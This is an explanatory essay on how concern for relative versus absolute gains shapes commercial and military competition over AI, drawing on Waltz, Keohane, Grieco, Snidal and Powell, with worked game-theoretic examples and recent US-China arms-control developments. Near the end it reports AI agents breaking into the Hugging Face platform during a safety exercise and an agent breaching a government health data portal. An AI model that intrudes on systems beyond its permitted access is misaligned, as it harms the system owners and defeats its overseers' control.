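# Relative gains in military and commercial competition over AI

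## What are relative and absolute gains?

An absolute gain is what a party gets from an agreement compared with having no agreement. A relative gain is what it gets compared with what its rival gets. A deal can benefit both sides and still leave one further behind the other. Scholars of international relations have argued since the late 1970s over which measure governments use when a rival offers a deal. The argument matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments want the technology for their armed forces, companies want it for profit, and people who worry about its dangers have asked both to hold back.

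Suppose two companies, and separately two states, are offered an agreement under which neither party may train an AI model larger than its largest existing one for a year. The companies sell to the same customers. Each would save the cost of a training run but lose some sales that a better model would have brought in. If the savings exceed the lost sales and each company trusts the other to comply, both have a reason to sign, and it hardly matters to either if the other saves more. The two states have armed forces that plan against each other. Both might be safer with the limit, but either may still refuse it. The government that is behind has to consider whether it would be accepting a year of inferiority, and the government that is ahead has to consider whether its rival would use the year to catch up in some way the limit does not cover.

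Rival states have signed arms control treaties, and companies may have reason to refuse similar agreements. A company may believe that the first developer to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work, will get nearly all the gains. It then has as much reason as any military to care who comes out ahead.

### Counting the gains

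*Neo-institutional realism* (Lieshout, 1992) gives an example in which one state expects 25 units of some good from an agreement and its partner expects 60. Both states gain in absolute terms, so the agreement is positive-sum, meaning that all parties can gain together. In relative terms, the first state loses 35 units and its partner gains 35. Relative gains between two states always sum to zero, because one side's lead is the other side's deficit. If two rivals counted only relative gains, every deal between them would therefore be zero-sum, with one's gain equal to the other's loss, and no terms could please both.

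The Open University's free course *China and the USA* makes the same point with national income. If China's economy grows faster than the American one, the gap between them narrows. An American government that cared only about the gap would have to count China's growth as a loss, however well its own economy was doing.

Hardly any party cares only about the gap between its own gain and its rival's. A party's utility can be written as its own gain minus r times its rival's gain, where r runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the party minds the rival's gain. Lieshout's first state values the deal at 25 and signs if r = 0, but values it at −35 and refuses if r = 1. Much of the disagreement about states and companies is about how large r is, and for which parties.

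Everyday definitions of cooperation tend to assume which kind of gain matters. *Interactions*, a W. W. Norton textbook chapter on international politics, defines cooperation as the parties adopting policies that make at least one of them better off and none worse off. The deal of 25 and 60 passes that test if "worse off" refers to what each state has, but fails if it refers to each state's position relative to the other.

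### Two games and a missing authority

Two simple games appear throughout this literature. In the AI version of the prisoner's dilemma, two developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each would most like to race while the other holds back, followed by both holding back, both racing, and, worst of all, holding back alone. Racing is the better choice whatever the other does, so both race, even though both would prefer mutual restraint. To defect is to break or stay out of a restraint that others keep.

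The stag hunt changes one thing in that ranking by making mutual restraint the best outcome for each developer, ahead of racing while the other holds back. The name comes from a story in which hunters can catch a stag only together, while any one of them can catch a hare alone. A developer in a stag hunt will hold back as long as it expects the other to do so, because it would do worse by racing. If either doubts the other, the restraint can break down. Which game describes AI depends a good deal on what the developers believe about winning. A developer that thinks a reckless race could end badly even for the winner is in something closer to a stag hunt.

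In either game, an outside authority that punished defection would solve the problem, but no authority above states can enforce their agreements. International relations scholars call this condition anarchy, which does not imply disorder. *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (Oye, 1985) concludes that states therefore "cannot guarantee that they will adhere to their promises." *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, by Jervis, observes that the lack of a sovereign causes trouble even for governments that are satisfied with the status quo.

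Both games, as people usually set them up, are about absolute gains. Each player compares only its own possible outcomes and ignores the other player's. Each fears betrayal, meaning that it will hold back and the other will not. This differs from the fear that an honest partner will gain more from the deal, and the main dispute in the literature is whether that second fear remains once the first has been addressed.

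### Waltz, Keohane and Grieco

The starting point is Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979), which, according to John Mearsheimer's *Reckless States and Realism*, rests on two assumptions: states are the key actors and have no higher authority over them, and their primary motive is to survive. States therefore care greatly about their place in the balance of power and try to be somewhat stronger than their likely rivals. So an insecure state offered a mutually profitable deal will ask who would gain more from it. In a passage that the Open University reprints, Waltz argued that even large absolute gains for both sides will not make them cooperate so long as "each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities."

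In Waltz's argument, a state worries about how the other side will later use its larger gain, since wealth from a trade agreement can pay for warships. The extreme case is what writers on AI call a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to overpower all rivals. The argument gives a government reason to care about unequal gains only if it has reason to expect the other side to use them against it.

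Keohane (1984), in *After Hegemony*, also assumed a lawless world but reached a more hopeful conclusion. He asked how states could keep cooperating once the United States, which had led the creation of the postwar economic order, no longer dominated it. He first distinguished cooperation, in which parties adjust conflicting policies to make them compatible, from harmony, in which each party's self-interested policies already suit the others without adjustment.

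Keohane thought that such adjustments often fail for the same reasons that good bargains fail in a market. He drew on an argument by the economist Ronald Coase, which he illustrated with a paint factory whose soot dirties the washing at the laundry next door. The laundry could move its drying indoors for $20,000, and the factory could stop the soot for $10,000, so both gain if the laundry pays the factory any amount in between to do so. Coase argued that the owners would strike this bargain if the law settles who is liable, both know all the facts and bargaining costs nothing. Keohane pointed out that none of these conditions holds between states.

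Keohane argues that international regimes, the shared principles, rules and procedures that govern an area of relations between states, make cooperation more sensible by "lowering the likelihood of being double-crossed." His recurring example is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which set the world trade rules of his day. A government could still strike a discriminatory deal, but doing so now broke the rules, invited retaliation and harmed its other dealings. This turned a single play of the prisoner's dilemma into one round among many. Regular meetings and a secretariat also spread information and let governments see who keeps promises, which gives each of them a reputation to protect. Governments that make all their decisions in secret do worse, because partners put less trust in their commitments when they can't see how those decisions are made.

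All of this addresses cheating and leaves open how the gains are divided. In the laundry example, the laundry keeps $9,000 of the $10,000 benefit if it pays $11,000, while the factory gets $9,000 if the laundry pays $19,000. For Coase and Keohane, the split decides who profits but doesn't affect whether the bargain is efficient. That seems right for a laundry and a paint factory, since neither owner will use the surplus to attack the other. Keohane noted that governments can be different, because they may want "positional goods" such as high status and may then resist a mutually beneficial arrangement that helps others more. But his theory is mostly about other obstacles to cooperation.

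That resistance is the subject of Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988). Grieco accepted that institutions can protect states against cheats and free-riders, but he argued that Keohane and his allies had misread anarchy. They took it to mean that nobody enforces promises. For realists such as Waltz and Grieco, it also means that nothing guarantees a state against a neighbour's attempt to destroy it. States in that position become what Grieco called "defensive positionalists", which care above all about preventing others from improving their relative capabilities. Such a state will decline an agreement, leave it or limit its commitment if it expects its partners to gain more, even when its own absolute gain is large.

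Inspection does not reduce this fear. In the case of 25 and 60, an inspector can confirm that both states have kept every promise, but the partner still gains 60 to the other state's 25.

Grieco thought that a state worries far less about a gap in gains with an ally than with an antagonist. Institutionalists like Keohane prefer agreements with few signatories, because a small group is easier to negotiate with and police, while Grieco thought a larger group could help by reducing the scope for lopsided gains. The two schools disagree most about agreements whose benefits spill from one field into another, as when industrial progress also strengthens an army. Institutionalists expect such deals to attract states because the total gain is large, but Grieco expected them to put states off because an uneven commercial gain becomes an uneven military one. Economists would call the effect of a commercial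 gain on the military balance between states a security externality, and a general-purpose technology like AI would almost certainly produce some.

In *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, the institutionalists Keohane and Martin (1995) accepted that states are rational egoists, that no higher authority enforces their agreements, and that they cooperate only where they have significant common interests. Institutionalists' disagreement with realists is therefore narrower than the labels suggest, and concerns what a self-interested state wants when it is in danger.

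Lieshout, who accepted the realist premises but thought the conclusion too gloomy, raised a better objection to Grieco. Grieco's rule compares a state's gain with its partner's, but compares neither with what would happen without a deal. A government facing destruction by a third power will join an alliance even if it loathes how much more its ally gains. The rule also fails in the other direction, since a state will reject an agreement that favours it over its partner if it prefers the status quo. This matters a lot for AI because the alternative to a limit is whatever the race would have brought, which may be nothing like the present. The more dangerous a government believes the race to be, the more unequal a limit it should be willing to accept.

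### Why trade is easier than arms

Charles Lipson (1984), in *International Cooperation in Economic and Security Affairs*, asked why states have built much more extensive institutions for economic affairs than for security. He looked for the answer in the strategic interactions and expectations typical of each field. Economic dealings repeat, and the stakes are modest in most rounds. A government that finds a trading partner cheating has lost some money and can retaliate next month. Betrayal over security can do grave harm at once, perhaps before the victim can respond, and military decisions are harder to monitor. A state that might not survive being cheated cannot rely on the prospect of future dealings to keep its partner honest.

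The contrast between commercial and military AI developed from this idea. If a company secretly breaks a training limit, its competitor loses customers but can resume its own training. A state may not learn of a rival's secret program until the rival uses it.

Lipson argues that security cooperation is harder than economic cooperation because of the danger of cheating. Grieco's argument would give the same ranking, but because a gap in military power is more threatening than a gap in income. Quick and reliable detection of cheating would therefore remove much of Lipson's obstacle to security agreements but would not reduce Grieco's. Lipson's optimism about commercial cooperation also depends on the parties expecting to deal with each other again. If companies think that AGI will end the competition, they are no longer playing the kind of repeated game he had in mind.

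Economic cooperation has not always been easy either, even among friendly countries. Keohane cites a study by Davis Bobrow and Robert Kudrle of joint energy research in the International Energy Agency, a body formed by oil-consuming countries, where commercial interests and other national rivalries appeared to have blocked extensive cooperation. AI has more in common with commercially valuable research than with tariffs, so the case should be somewhat relevant to cooperation over AI.

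### Who is competing, and what they might limit

"Commercial" competition here means competition for customers, revenue and investment among frontier developers, the companies that build AI models at or near the highest current capability. "Military" competition means competition among states, with their armed forces and intelligence services, for power over one another. The terms describe why a party wants to lead in AI. One company can sell the same model to a bank and to a defence ministry, and a government can back a company for commercial or military reasons.

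For most purposes, companies live under law and states do not. A company can sue over a broken contract, and its competitors do not attack it by force. But competition law may forbid a pact between competitors to slow down. Keohane compared international regimes with the "quasi-agreements" of a few large firms that dominate a market, which no court will enforce but which still steady the firms' behaviour. The comparison also works in reverse, because companies that want to restrain one another are uncomfortably close to the anarchy that states face. Keohane also remarked that states rarely disappear, whereas theories of competition rely on failing firms going out of business. If parties watch their rivals because they fear extinction, companies have good reason to watch theirs, although the people in a company survive its bankruptcy.

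Restraint is any limit on the pace, scale or use of AI that is tighter than competition would produce. Kinds of restraint differ in how they affect one competitor's lead over another.

A pause temporarily stops some activity, usually the training of larger models. It tends to preserve the ranking at the time of signing, which suits the leader, but much depends on which activities continue. If a pause covers training but not chip-making, the side that builds more chips will be stronger at the end than at the start.

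A speed limit lets development continue at a capped rate, and who benefits depends on the form of the cap. Suppose a leader has 200 units of computing power and a follower has 100. If each may double its stock in a year, they reach 400 and 200, so the ratio stays the same but the gap doubles. If each may add 100 units, they reach 300 and 200, so the gap stays the same but the follower goes from half the leader's stock to two-thirds. A speed limit might also apply to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable successors, where a small lead could compound.

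Safety standards set conditions, such as tests that a model must pass before release. They cost a developer little if it already meets them and much more if it does not, and a fixed cost of testing burdens a small company more than a large one. Compliance is fairly easy to check on a product that anyone can buy, but much harder on a system that an army keeps to itself.

A ban on a use forbids one application, such as letting an AI system launch nuclear weapons without a human decision, but does not restrict development. It changes the general ranking of competitors least, so they should fear unequal gains less than they would under a pause, unless one side was counting on the banned use to make up for weakness elsewhere. They may fear cheating more, because breaking the ban can take little more than installing new software on a system the owner is allowed to keep.

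## When does concern for relative position block an agreement?

In *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, Grieco wrote a state's utility as U = V − k(W − V), where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k is a positive number for the state's sensitivity to the gap between them. The institutionalists he was criticising had assumed that utility depends on V alone, and at least one of them, Arthur Stein, did so knowingly. Grieco quotes Stein as writing that this assumption "is very much a liberal, not mercantilist, view of self-interest."

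Suppose a deal gives A 9 and B 3, compared with no deal. B's utility is 3 − 6k, so B signs only if k is below 1/2. A's utility is 9 + 6k, because in this formula a state values a gap in its favour as much as it dislikes an equal gap against it. This does not quite match Grieco's description of states as defensive.

Since k has no upper limit, it is hard to tell whether a given value is large. Multiplying out the formula gives U = (1 + k)V − kW. Dividing by 1 + k does not change the state's preferences and gives V − rW, the state's own gain minus r times its rival's, where r = k/(1 + k). The weight r is 0 when k is 0, 0.5 when k is 1, and approaches 1 as k grows. B's utility from the deal is now 3 − 9r, so B signs only if r is below 1/3.

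In any two-party deal, a party signs if the ratio of its own gain to its rival's is greater than the weight r. Lieshout's first state, offered 25 against its partner's 60, would sign at any r below about 0.42.

Grieco thought that a state's k, its sensitivity to gaps in gains, varies. It is lower towards allies than antagonists, and it rises when the state is in relative decline. So the same government could accept a deal that gives it 3 and one partner 9, but refuse the same split with another partner.

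If B's r is above 1/3, B prefers no deal to a deal that both sides keep. Game theorists call this deadlock, and inspection cannot resolve it.

### When both sides gain equally

Concern for position can also destroy an agreement with equal gains, because it makes cheating more attractive. In a prisoner's dilemma between two AI developers, a developer that races while its rival holds back gets 5 and the rival gets 0. Each gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. (The payoffs here and in later examples are illustrative and don't come from the papers.) If each developer subtracts r times the other's payoff from its own, racing alone is still worth 5, mutual restraint 3 − 3r, mutual racing 1 − r, and holding back alone −5r. If they play only once, both race at any r.

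The developers may do better if they play the game every year. Suppose each holds back until the other races, then races forever. No response in this game is harsher. A developer that breaks the restraint gains an extra 2 + 3r in the first year, but in every later year it gets 1 − r instead of 3 − 3r, a loss of 2 − 2r. Its choice depends on its discount factor, d, which is the value it puts on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. The later losses add up to d/(1 − d) times the yearly loss. Restraint holds if this total is at least as large as the immediate gain, which requires a discount factor of at least (2 + 3r)/(4 + r).

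| Weight r | Immediate gain from cheating | Loss in each later year | Discount factor needed | Expected length of the contest needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 2 years |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 1.5 | 0.65 | 2.8 years |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.78 | 4.5 years |
| 0.75 | 4.25 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 9.5 years |
| 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 (impossible) | no finite length |

The last column applies to developers that discount the future only because the contest might end. At r = 0 they would keep the restraint even if each year had a 50 per cent chance of being the last. At r = 0.5 they would keep it only if that chance were no more than about 22 per cent. At r = 1 the restraint always fails, because a party that cares only about the gap does not value a gain that its rival shares equally, so losing that gain does not punish it.

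This model captures part of the effect of believing in a winner-take-all race. Suppose two companies think there is a 30 per cent chance each year that somebody will reach AGI and end the competition. If they otherwise value next year as much as this one, their discount factor is 0.7, and the restraint holds only if r is at most about 0.35. This calculation leaves out the prize for reaching AGI first. Models of AI races add that prize, along with a choice about safety.

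When the gains are equal, faster inspection helps by shortening the time a cheat enjoys its lead, though no speed of inspection is enough at r = 1. A developer with an r of 0.5 needs a discount factor of about 0.78 to keep to a limit. If it values a payoff a year away at 0.61 of one today, it would break the limit if cheating took a year to discover. If inspectors could discover cheating in six months, the discount factor for that period would be the square root of 0.61, or about 0.78, and the developer would just about comply.

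Patience has a cost as well. Fearon, in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that a long future makes an agreement easier to enforce but also gives each side more reason to hold out for better terms, because it will live with those terms for longer. Suppose a party can accept terms worth 3 a year now, or get nothing this year and terms worth 6 a year from next year. Waiting pays if its discount factor is above 0.5. Two developers with the 0.78 needed for restraint at r = 0.5 could therefore be patient enough to keep a limit and still spend a year arguing over what it should be. (A party with a positive r would also look at what its rival got from the delay, which this small example ignores.)

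The calculation also assumes that the two sides play the same game every year. *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point*, a political scientist's blog post last updated in 2025, argues that two sides are no longer playing a prisoner's dilemma if one can eliminate the other. In that case, a high discount factor would not deter cheating.

### A game that withstands some rivalry

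Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that concern for relative gains matters much less when the situation is not already a prisoner's dilemma.

In a stag hunt, suppose each developer gets 4 if both show restraint and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 1 and its rival gets 0. When each developer subtracts r times its rival's payoff from its own, a developer facing a restrained rival gets 4 − 4r from restraint and 1 from racing. It therefore prefers restraint until r passes 3/4, which corresponds to k = 3 in Grieco's formula. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, restraint fails at every r, including 0.

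Above 3/4, each developer does better by racing whatever the rival does, although both still prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so the stag hunt has become a prisoner's dilemma. This fits another of Snidal's conclusions, that concern for relative gains between two actors is an important reason for treating anarchy as a prisoner's dilemma.

The 3/4 threshold applies only if each developer is sure the other will hold back. In practice each will have doubts, and the higher r is, the more confident it must be to hold back. With these payoffs, a developer holds back if it thinks the probability that its rival will do the same is at least 1/(4 − 4r). That minimum is 25 per cent at r = 0, 50 per cent at r = 0.5 and 100 per cent at r = 3/4. Two developers that both consider the race dangerous could therefore fail to hold back at an r well below 3/4 because neither trusts the other enough.

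### What happens with more than two rivals

Snidal's best-known result is that relative gains impede cooperation most when there are only two actors, and less as more competitors join. This is because a state with several rivals compares itself with each of them. If it signs a trade deal that favours its partner, it loses relative to the partner but gains relative to the rivals that did not sign.

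Adding states outside the deal can quickly make B more willing to accept 3 when A gets 9. Suppose B compares its own gain with the average gain of all its rivals, and states outside the deal gain nothing. With one outsider, the average is 4.5, and B signs if r is below 2/3 rather than 1/3. With two outsiders, the average falls to 3, and B signs if r is below 1. B still gains 6 less than A, but it gains 3 more than each outsider.

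Averaging assumes that B watches all its rivals equally. A government that worries about only one other state is still in the two-party case, however many states there are. If B has four rivals but gives A half of its attention, the gain B worries about is 4.5, and it signs if r is below 2/3. Snidal himself allowed that relative gains may shape the pattern of cooperation when a few states are the most central. That is a large exception for AI, where a government may well care much more about one foreign competitor than about all the others.

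Extending the result to restraint is an inference, not one of Snidal's findings. Two traders keep most of the gains from their deal and so move ahead of outsiders, but two developers that slow down may fall behind outsiders, who can keep training and win the pair's disappointed customers. The outsiders also benefit from any reduction in danger, since the pair cannot make AI safer only for itself.

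Suppose two of five developers agree to slow down. Each member gains 1, because the lower danger is worth more to it than the sales it loses. Each of the three outsiders gains 2, from the lower danger and the extra sales. A member's four rivals therefore gain an average of 1.75 (1, 2, 2 and 2), and its utility is 1 − 1.75r, where r is the weight it puts on its rivals' average gain. The two stay in the agreement only if r is below about 0.57. If they were the only developers, each would gain 1 and would stay in at any r below 1.

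So extra competitors make a partial slowdown harder to sustain, whereas they made the trade deal easier. The threshold continues to fall as more developers stay outside, although with these payoffs it never drops below 0.5. It rises as outsiders join, from about 0.67 with three of the five inside to 0.8 with four and 1 with all five, so Grieco's preference for larger groups looks right in this case.

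However, a larger group brings back the older problem of free riding. If three developers have slowed down and two would continue without the third, the third gains 2 by leaving instead of 1 by staying, so it would want to leave even at r = 0. A pair avoids this problem as long as both members know that the agreement ends if either leaves.

All of this depends on outsiders gaining more than members. That seems likely for a cap on training, but some restraints could favor members. Two developers that adopt a testing standard may move ahead of the outsiders if cautious customers prefer their products as a result. If each outsider gains only 0.5 in the example with five developers, a member's rivals gain 0.625 on average, and the pair stays in at any r. Snidal's result would carry over to such a restraint, but probably not to a slowdown by a few of the leading developers.

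### Where the weight comes from

So far r has been fixed for each state or company. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, asked why a state would give weight to relative position at all. Scholars had usually attributed the dispute between realists and institutionalists to different assumptions about what states want. Powell used a simple game-theoretic model to attribute it to the constraints that states face, and he showed that many of the differences between the two schools appear as special cases of the model.

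He assumes that states care only about how well they themselves end up. A deal today may give one state more than the other, and the state that gains more may later be able to use that gain against the other. It will do so if its own losses would be acceptable. The other state expects this and refuses the deal. It acts as if it disliked its rival's gain, but it only wants to protect its own future. If using the gain would bring the rival unacceptable losses, the same state accepts the same deal.

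For example, suppose states A and B each start with 20 units, and neither puts any weight on the other's gain. The deal again gives A 9 and B 3, leaving A with 29 and B with 23. Suppose also that a lead of 6 is just enough for one state to conquer the other and take everything it has.

If war would cost A 10 units, A would attack after the deal to take B's 23 units. B would be left with nothing, but it would have 20 units without the deal, so it refuses. If war would cost A 30 units, A would lose 7 by attacking, so it stays at peace. B then keeps its 23 units, 3 more than it would have without the deal, so it signs.

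Someone who saw only B's decisions would conclude that its r was above 1/3 in the first case and below 1/3 in the second, although its preferences were the same in both. B would accept a split of 6 each regardless of the cost of war, because neither side would have a lead to exploit. A also has reason to regret B's refusal. It would like to promise not to attack in return for its 9 units, but when war costs only 10, B has no reason to believe the promise and nobody can enforce it.

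B will usually be unsure whether A would find an attack worthwhile. It must then choose between a certain 20 units without the agreement and a chance of keeping 23 with it, so it signs only if it puts the probability of an attack at about 13 per cent or less. A fairly small risk is enough to prevent an agreement because B would gain only 3 units by signing and could lose the 20 it would have had otherwise.

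Grieco's formula can still be useful as what economists call a reduced form, which captures the result of a longer process without showing the steps. Suppose each unit that A gains exposes B to an expected later loss of 0.4 units. B will turn down the deal that gives A 9 units and B 3, just as a state with an r of 0.4 would. If better defences cut the expected loss to 0.2 units, the deal is worth 3 − 1.8, or 1.2, to B, so B signs.

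Grieco claimed that a state's utility must contain one term for absolute gains and another for relative gains. Powell (1994), in *Anarchy in international relations theory*, replied that this may be true of a particular model but is not true of all models. He accepted that Grieco's formula could be read as a reduced form but doubted that Grieco saw it that way.

Powell also suggested that scholars may have mistaken facts about states' behaviour for facts about their preferences because much of the earlier work, including Keohane's and Jervis's, concentrated on the prisoner's dilemma. In a single round of that game, a player's best move is the same whatever the other player does, so you can predict its move from its preferences alone. In most other games, you also need to know what the player expects the other side to do.

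*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* explains Powell's approach by comparing states with firms. Economists assume that a firm maximises profit whether it is a monopolist or one of many small competitors, and they explain differences in behaviour by differences in the market, not in what firms want. Similarly, states may become more or less concerned about relative gains as their security changes. The post adds that anarchy cannot explain such changes, because it is always present.

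Powell's account is more useful for designing a limit on AI. Negotiators can do little about a government's simple dislike of its rival's gains except change how the gains are divided, but if the government fears what the rival will do with them, negotiators can also try to make the gains harder to use. Powell's argument is about states, but it extends to companies too. A company cannot conquer a competitor, but it may be able to use a larger gain to cut prices or hire away the competitor's engineers. A company that expects a competitor to do this will behave as if it cared about relative gains (an r above zero), even if its managers care only about profit.

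### The exchange of 1993

Grieco replied to both models in *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993). He called Powell's model constructive but objected that it ignored other important sources of sensitivity to relative gains. He was more critical of Snidal's model, arguing that its assumptions allowed Snidal to avoid the realist arguments instead of confronting them.

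Snidal answered with an additional proof meant to show that his central result, that relative gains matter less as the number of states grows, did not depend on the assumptions that concerned Grieco. Powell discussed the value of different assumptions about preferences and constraints. Both said they wanted a theory that paid more attention to context and built on elements of realism and neoliberalism.

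Snidal's extra proof makes it harder to dismiss his result as the product of one convenient set-up. But the size of the effect depends on how many rivals a state watches and whether those rivals gain from a deal they haven't signed, and the proof can't establish either for a particular negotiation.

Grieco's objection to Powell seems to me the harder one to answer if "sensitivity" covers more than the fear of attack. For instance, a state could use a larger gain to dictate the terms of later trade deals without threatening war. Making war more expensive would then reduce its partner's concern but not remove it. Powell's general method could include this kind of pressure as another constraint, but the more ways a state can exploit a lead, the closer its partner's behavior comes to what Grieco's formula predicts.

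The blog post takes a more radical position, drawing on the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner. It argues that all gains are relative in bargaining, because states are dividing something and a better share for one means a worse share for the other. This is right about the division, but it overlooks that A and B get the 12 units only if they agree. At r = 0, B would rather have 3 units than nothing, even while it argues for 6.

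The post's criticism that the original debate was largely about what to assume is more convincing. B's refusal of a deal does not by itself show whether B cares about rank or fears what A will do next. A change in circumstances can help distinguish the two. If a government has rejected an unequal limit on AI and its rival then loses the ability to exploit the difference, the government may now accept the same terms, in which case Powell's explanation looks more plausible. If it still refuses, it may care about rank for its own sake, or, as Grieco could reply, the rival may have some other way of using its lead.

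## Why is a military lead in AI hard to bargain away, and what have states agreed?

Realists can explain why a government might refuse a limit on military AI that would make its country safer. A military lead is valuable only because another state lacks it. The state that is ahead can use it to coerce the one that is behind, which has no higher authority to turn to. So a small unequal gain may matter more to a government than a benefit both sides share.

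Suppose a limit on military AI would be worth 10 units to each of two states because it makes accidents less likely. The limit also suits one side's forces better, so the other side's chance of prevailing in a future crisis falls by 5 percentage points. If prevailing in that crisis is worth 300 units, the disadvantaged state expects to lose 15 units and gain 10, so it refuses. As in Powell's model, the state fears what its rival could do with its gain, not the gain itself. It would sign if the shift were less than about 3.3 points.

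The argument is strongest when the stakes of the crisis are high, the limit noticeably changes the odds and the shared benefit is modest. Military AI does not always meet these conditions.

### Defensive uses and the security dilemma

Some military uses of AI would be valuable even if every other army had them. For example, a model that finds flaws in a power grid's software lets engineers repair them, which protects the grid against criminals as well as foreign states. If two rivals both use AI this way, each becomes safer.

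However, a rival may not be able to tell that the use is defensive. Jervis's 1978 article is about this problem, known as the security dilemma, in which many steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, even if it doesn't intend to attack them. He thought the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether the weapons for each look different.

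If attack is easier and offensive and defensive weapons look alike, even states that want only to be left alone have reason to arm quickly and perhaps strike first. If defence is easier and the weapons look different, a state can protect itself without alarming its neighbours, who can infer something about its intentions from the weapons it chooses. The two mixed cases are less dangerous than the first. If defence is easier but the weapons look alike, a state can't read its neighbour's intentions, but it has time to wait and see. If attack is easier but the weapons look different, a build-up of offensive weapons at least serves as a warning.

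Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart. A model that can find a software flaw for repair can usually find it for an attack, and a program that schedules supply trucks works equally well for an invasion. A treaty that banned only offensive AI would therefore be almost impossible for inspectors to verify, except for a few uses with a distinctive physical form, such as a mine-clearing robot. It is still unclear whether AI makes attack or defence easier. In cyber operations, the answer may depend on whether defenders can repair flaws faster than attackers can exploit them.

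### Nuclear weapons, short leads and accidents

Even a real lead may give a state little leverage over a rival with nuclear weapons. The United States, Russia and China could each destroy an attacker's cities even after losing every conventional battle, so nobody can easily force them to give up anything vital. This lowers the stakes of a crisis. If prevailing is worth 100 units rather than 300, a state whose chance of prevailing falls by 5 percentage points loses only 5 units, less than the 10 it gains from the limit, so it signs.

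Jervis treated nuclear deterrence as a substitute for defence, which reverses the usual idea of a defensive weapon. A missile submarine threatens cities, but it makes a first strike pointless because it can retaliate. A shield over cities looks defensive, but a rival may fear that the shield's owner could strike first and survive the weakened retaliation. AI that could find submarines or disable command networks would be alarming for the same reason, since it would push the stakes back up towards 300. A lead in military logistics would not have that effect.

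Nuclear deterrence is less useful in smaller contests, because few people would believe a threat to answer a cyberattack or a blockade with nuclear weapons. Most states also do not have nuclear weapons, although some have an ally that does.

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) disputes the idea that a lead in AI lasts long enough to justify giving up safety rules for it. Abiri reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months. Those figures are more than a year old, and performance on tests isn't the same as military strength. Still, a short lead would weaken the case for refusing a limit. If the crisis is equally likely to come in any of the next ten years and the 5-point disadvantage lasts for only one of them, the expected loss falls from 15 units to 1.5. This assumes the leader can't choose the timing; if it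 can, it has good reason to start the crisis while it is ahead.

The risk of accidents increases the benefit of restraint. If the limit in the example were worth 20 units to each side rather than 10, the disadvantaged state would sign even with 300 units at stake. Incidents in 2026 made accidents easier to imagine. According to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise, and Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche said that if agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it was unclear how either government would assure the other that the intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

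Without a treaty, a government can still test its own AI systems to prevent accidents, and it has reason to do so whatever its rival does. It needs an agreement only to prevent accidents that start on the other side or that happen because both sides are hurrying.

The size of that benefit is hard to judge. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, warned in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. But he also said concrete scenarios of how an AI error might start or prolong a war are still lacking. Without them, a cautious government may give more weight to losing position, which its military planners already know how to estimate.

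### Why inspection can make things worse

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020) begins with a puzzle that arises even if states care only about absolute gains. Two states that arm against each other may both end up poorer, with the balance of power unchanged. They could save the money by agreeing to arm less, but they seldom do.

Coe and Vaynman attribute the difficulty of arms control to the need for monitoring. Each side has to reveal enough about its weapons to show that it is complying, but an enemy can use the same information to plan an attack. If every inspection thorough enough to catch a cheat would also expose serious weaknesses, the two states will keep arming. They find evidence of this trade-off in Iraq's weapons programmes after the Gulf War, the competition among the great powers between the world wars, and the Cold War. Three cases can't establish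 how often monitoring is the main obstacle, but these account for almost 40 per cent of all arming in the past two centuries.

In the example with 100 units at stake, the disadvantaged state gained 10 units from the limit and lost 5. If inspections also revealed its weaknesses to its rival, and it lost another 6 percentage points (worth 6 units) as a result, the limit would leave it 1 unit worse off and it would refuse. Grieco thought that inspection did nothing to reduce the fear of unequal gains. Coe and Vaynman's argument is more discouraging, because in it inspection itself creates an unequal gain.

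Military AI looks hard to monitor. Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite images without learning how the missiles work. To check that a targeting system waits for human approval, they would probably have to examine its software, and in doing so they may learn how to deceive it. Counting chips or measuring a data centre's electricity use would reveal fewer secrets, but it wouldn't show whether a bank or an army was using the computers.

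### Civilian law stops at the barracks gate

The European Union's AI Act puts binding duties on companies, but Article 2(3) exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption applies to private contractors as well as ministries, but a company that adapts a military system for police work has to comply with the Act for that use.

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened an AI convention for signature in 2024. Article 3 excludes national defence and lets each party exempt activities that protect its national security, provided they are consistent with international law.

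These exclusions are weaker evidence about military AI than they may seem. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute of 1949 keeps national defence out of its work. Neither body could easily have written rules for armies, whatever its members thought about AI. China also took no part in negotiating the convention, and the governments that accepted these civilian rules are mostly friendly to one another, so we can't infer much about what rivals would accept.

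### Promises about military use

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, describe the agreement as also keeping AI out of nuclear command and control systems, but the White House's account mentioned only human control over the decision. A president could satisfy that wording while relying on AI to interpret warnings of an attack. Neither side gave the other a way to verify compliance.

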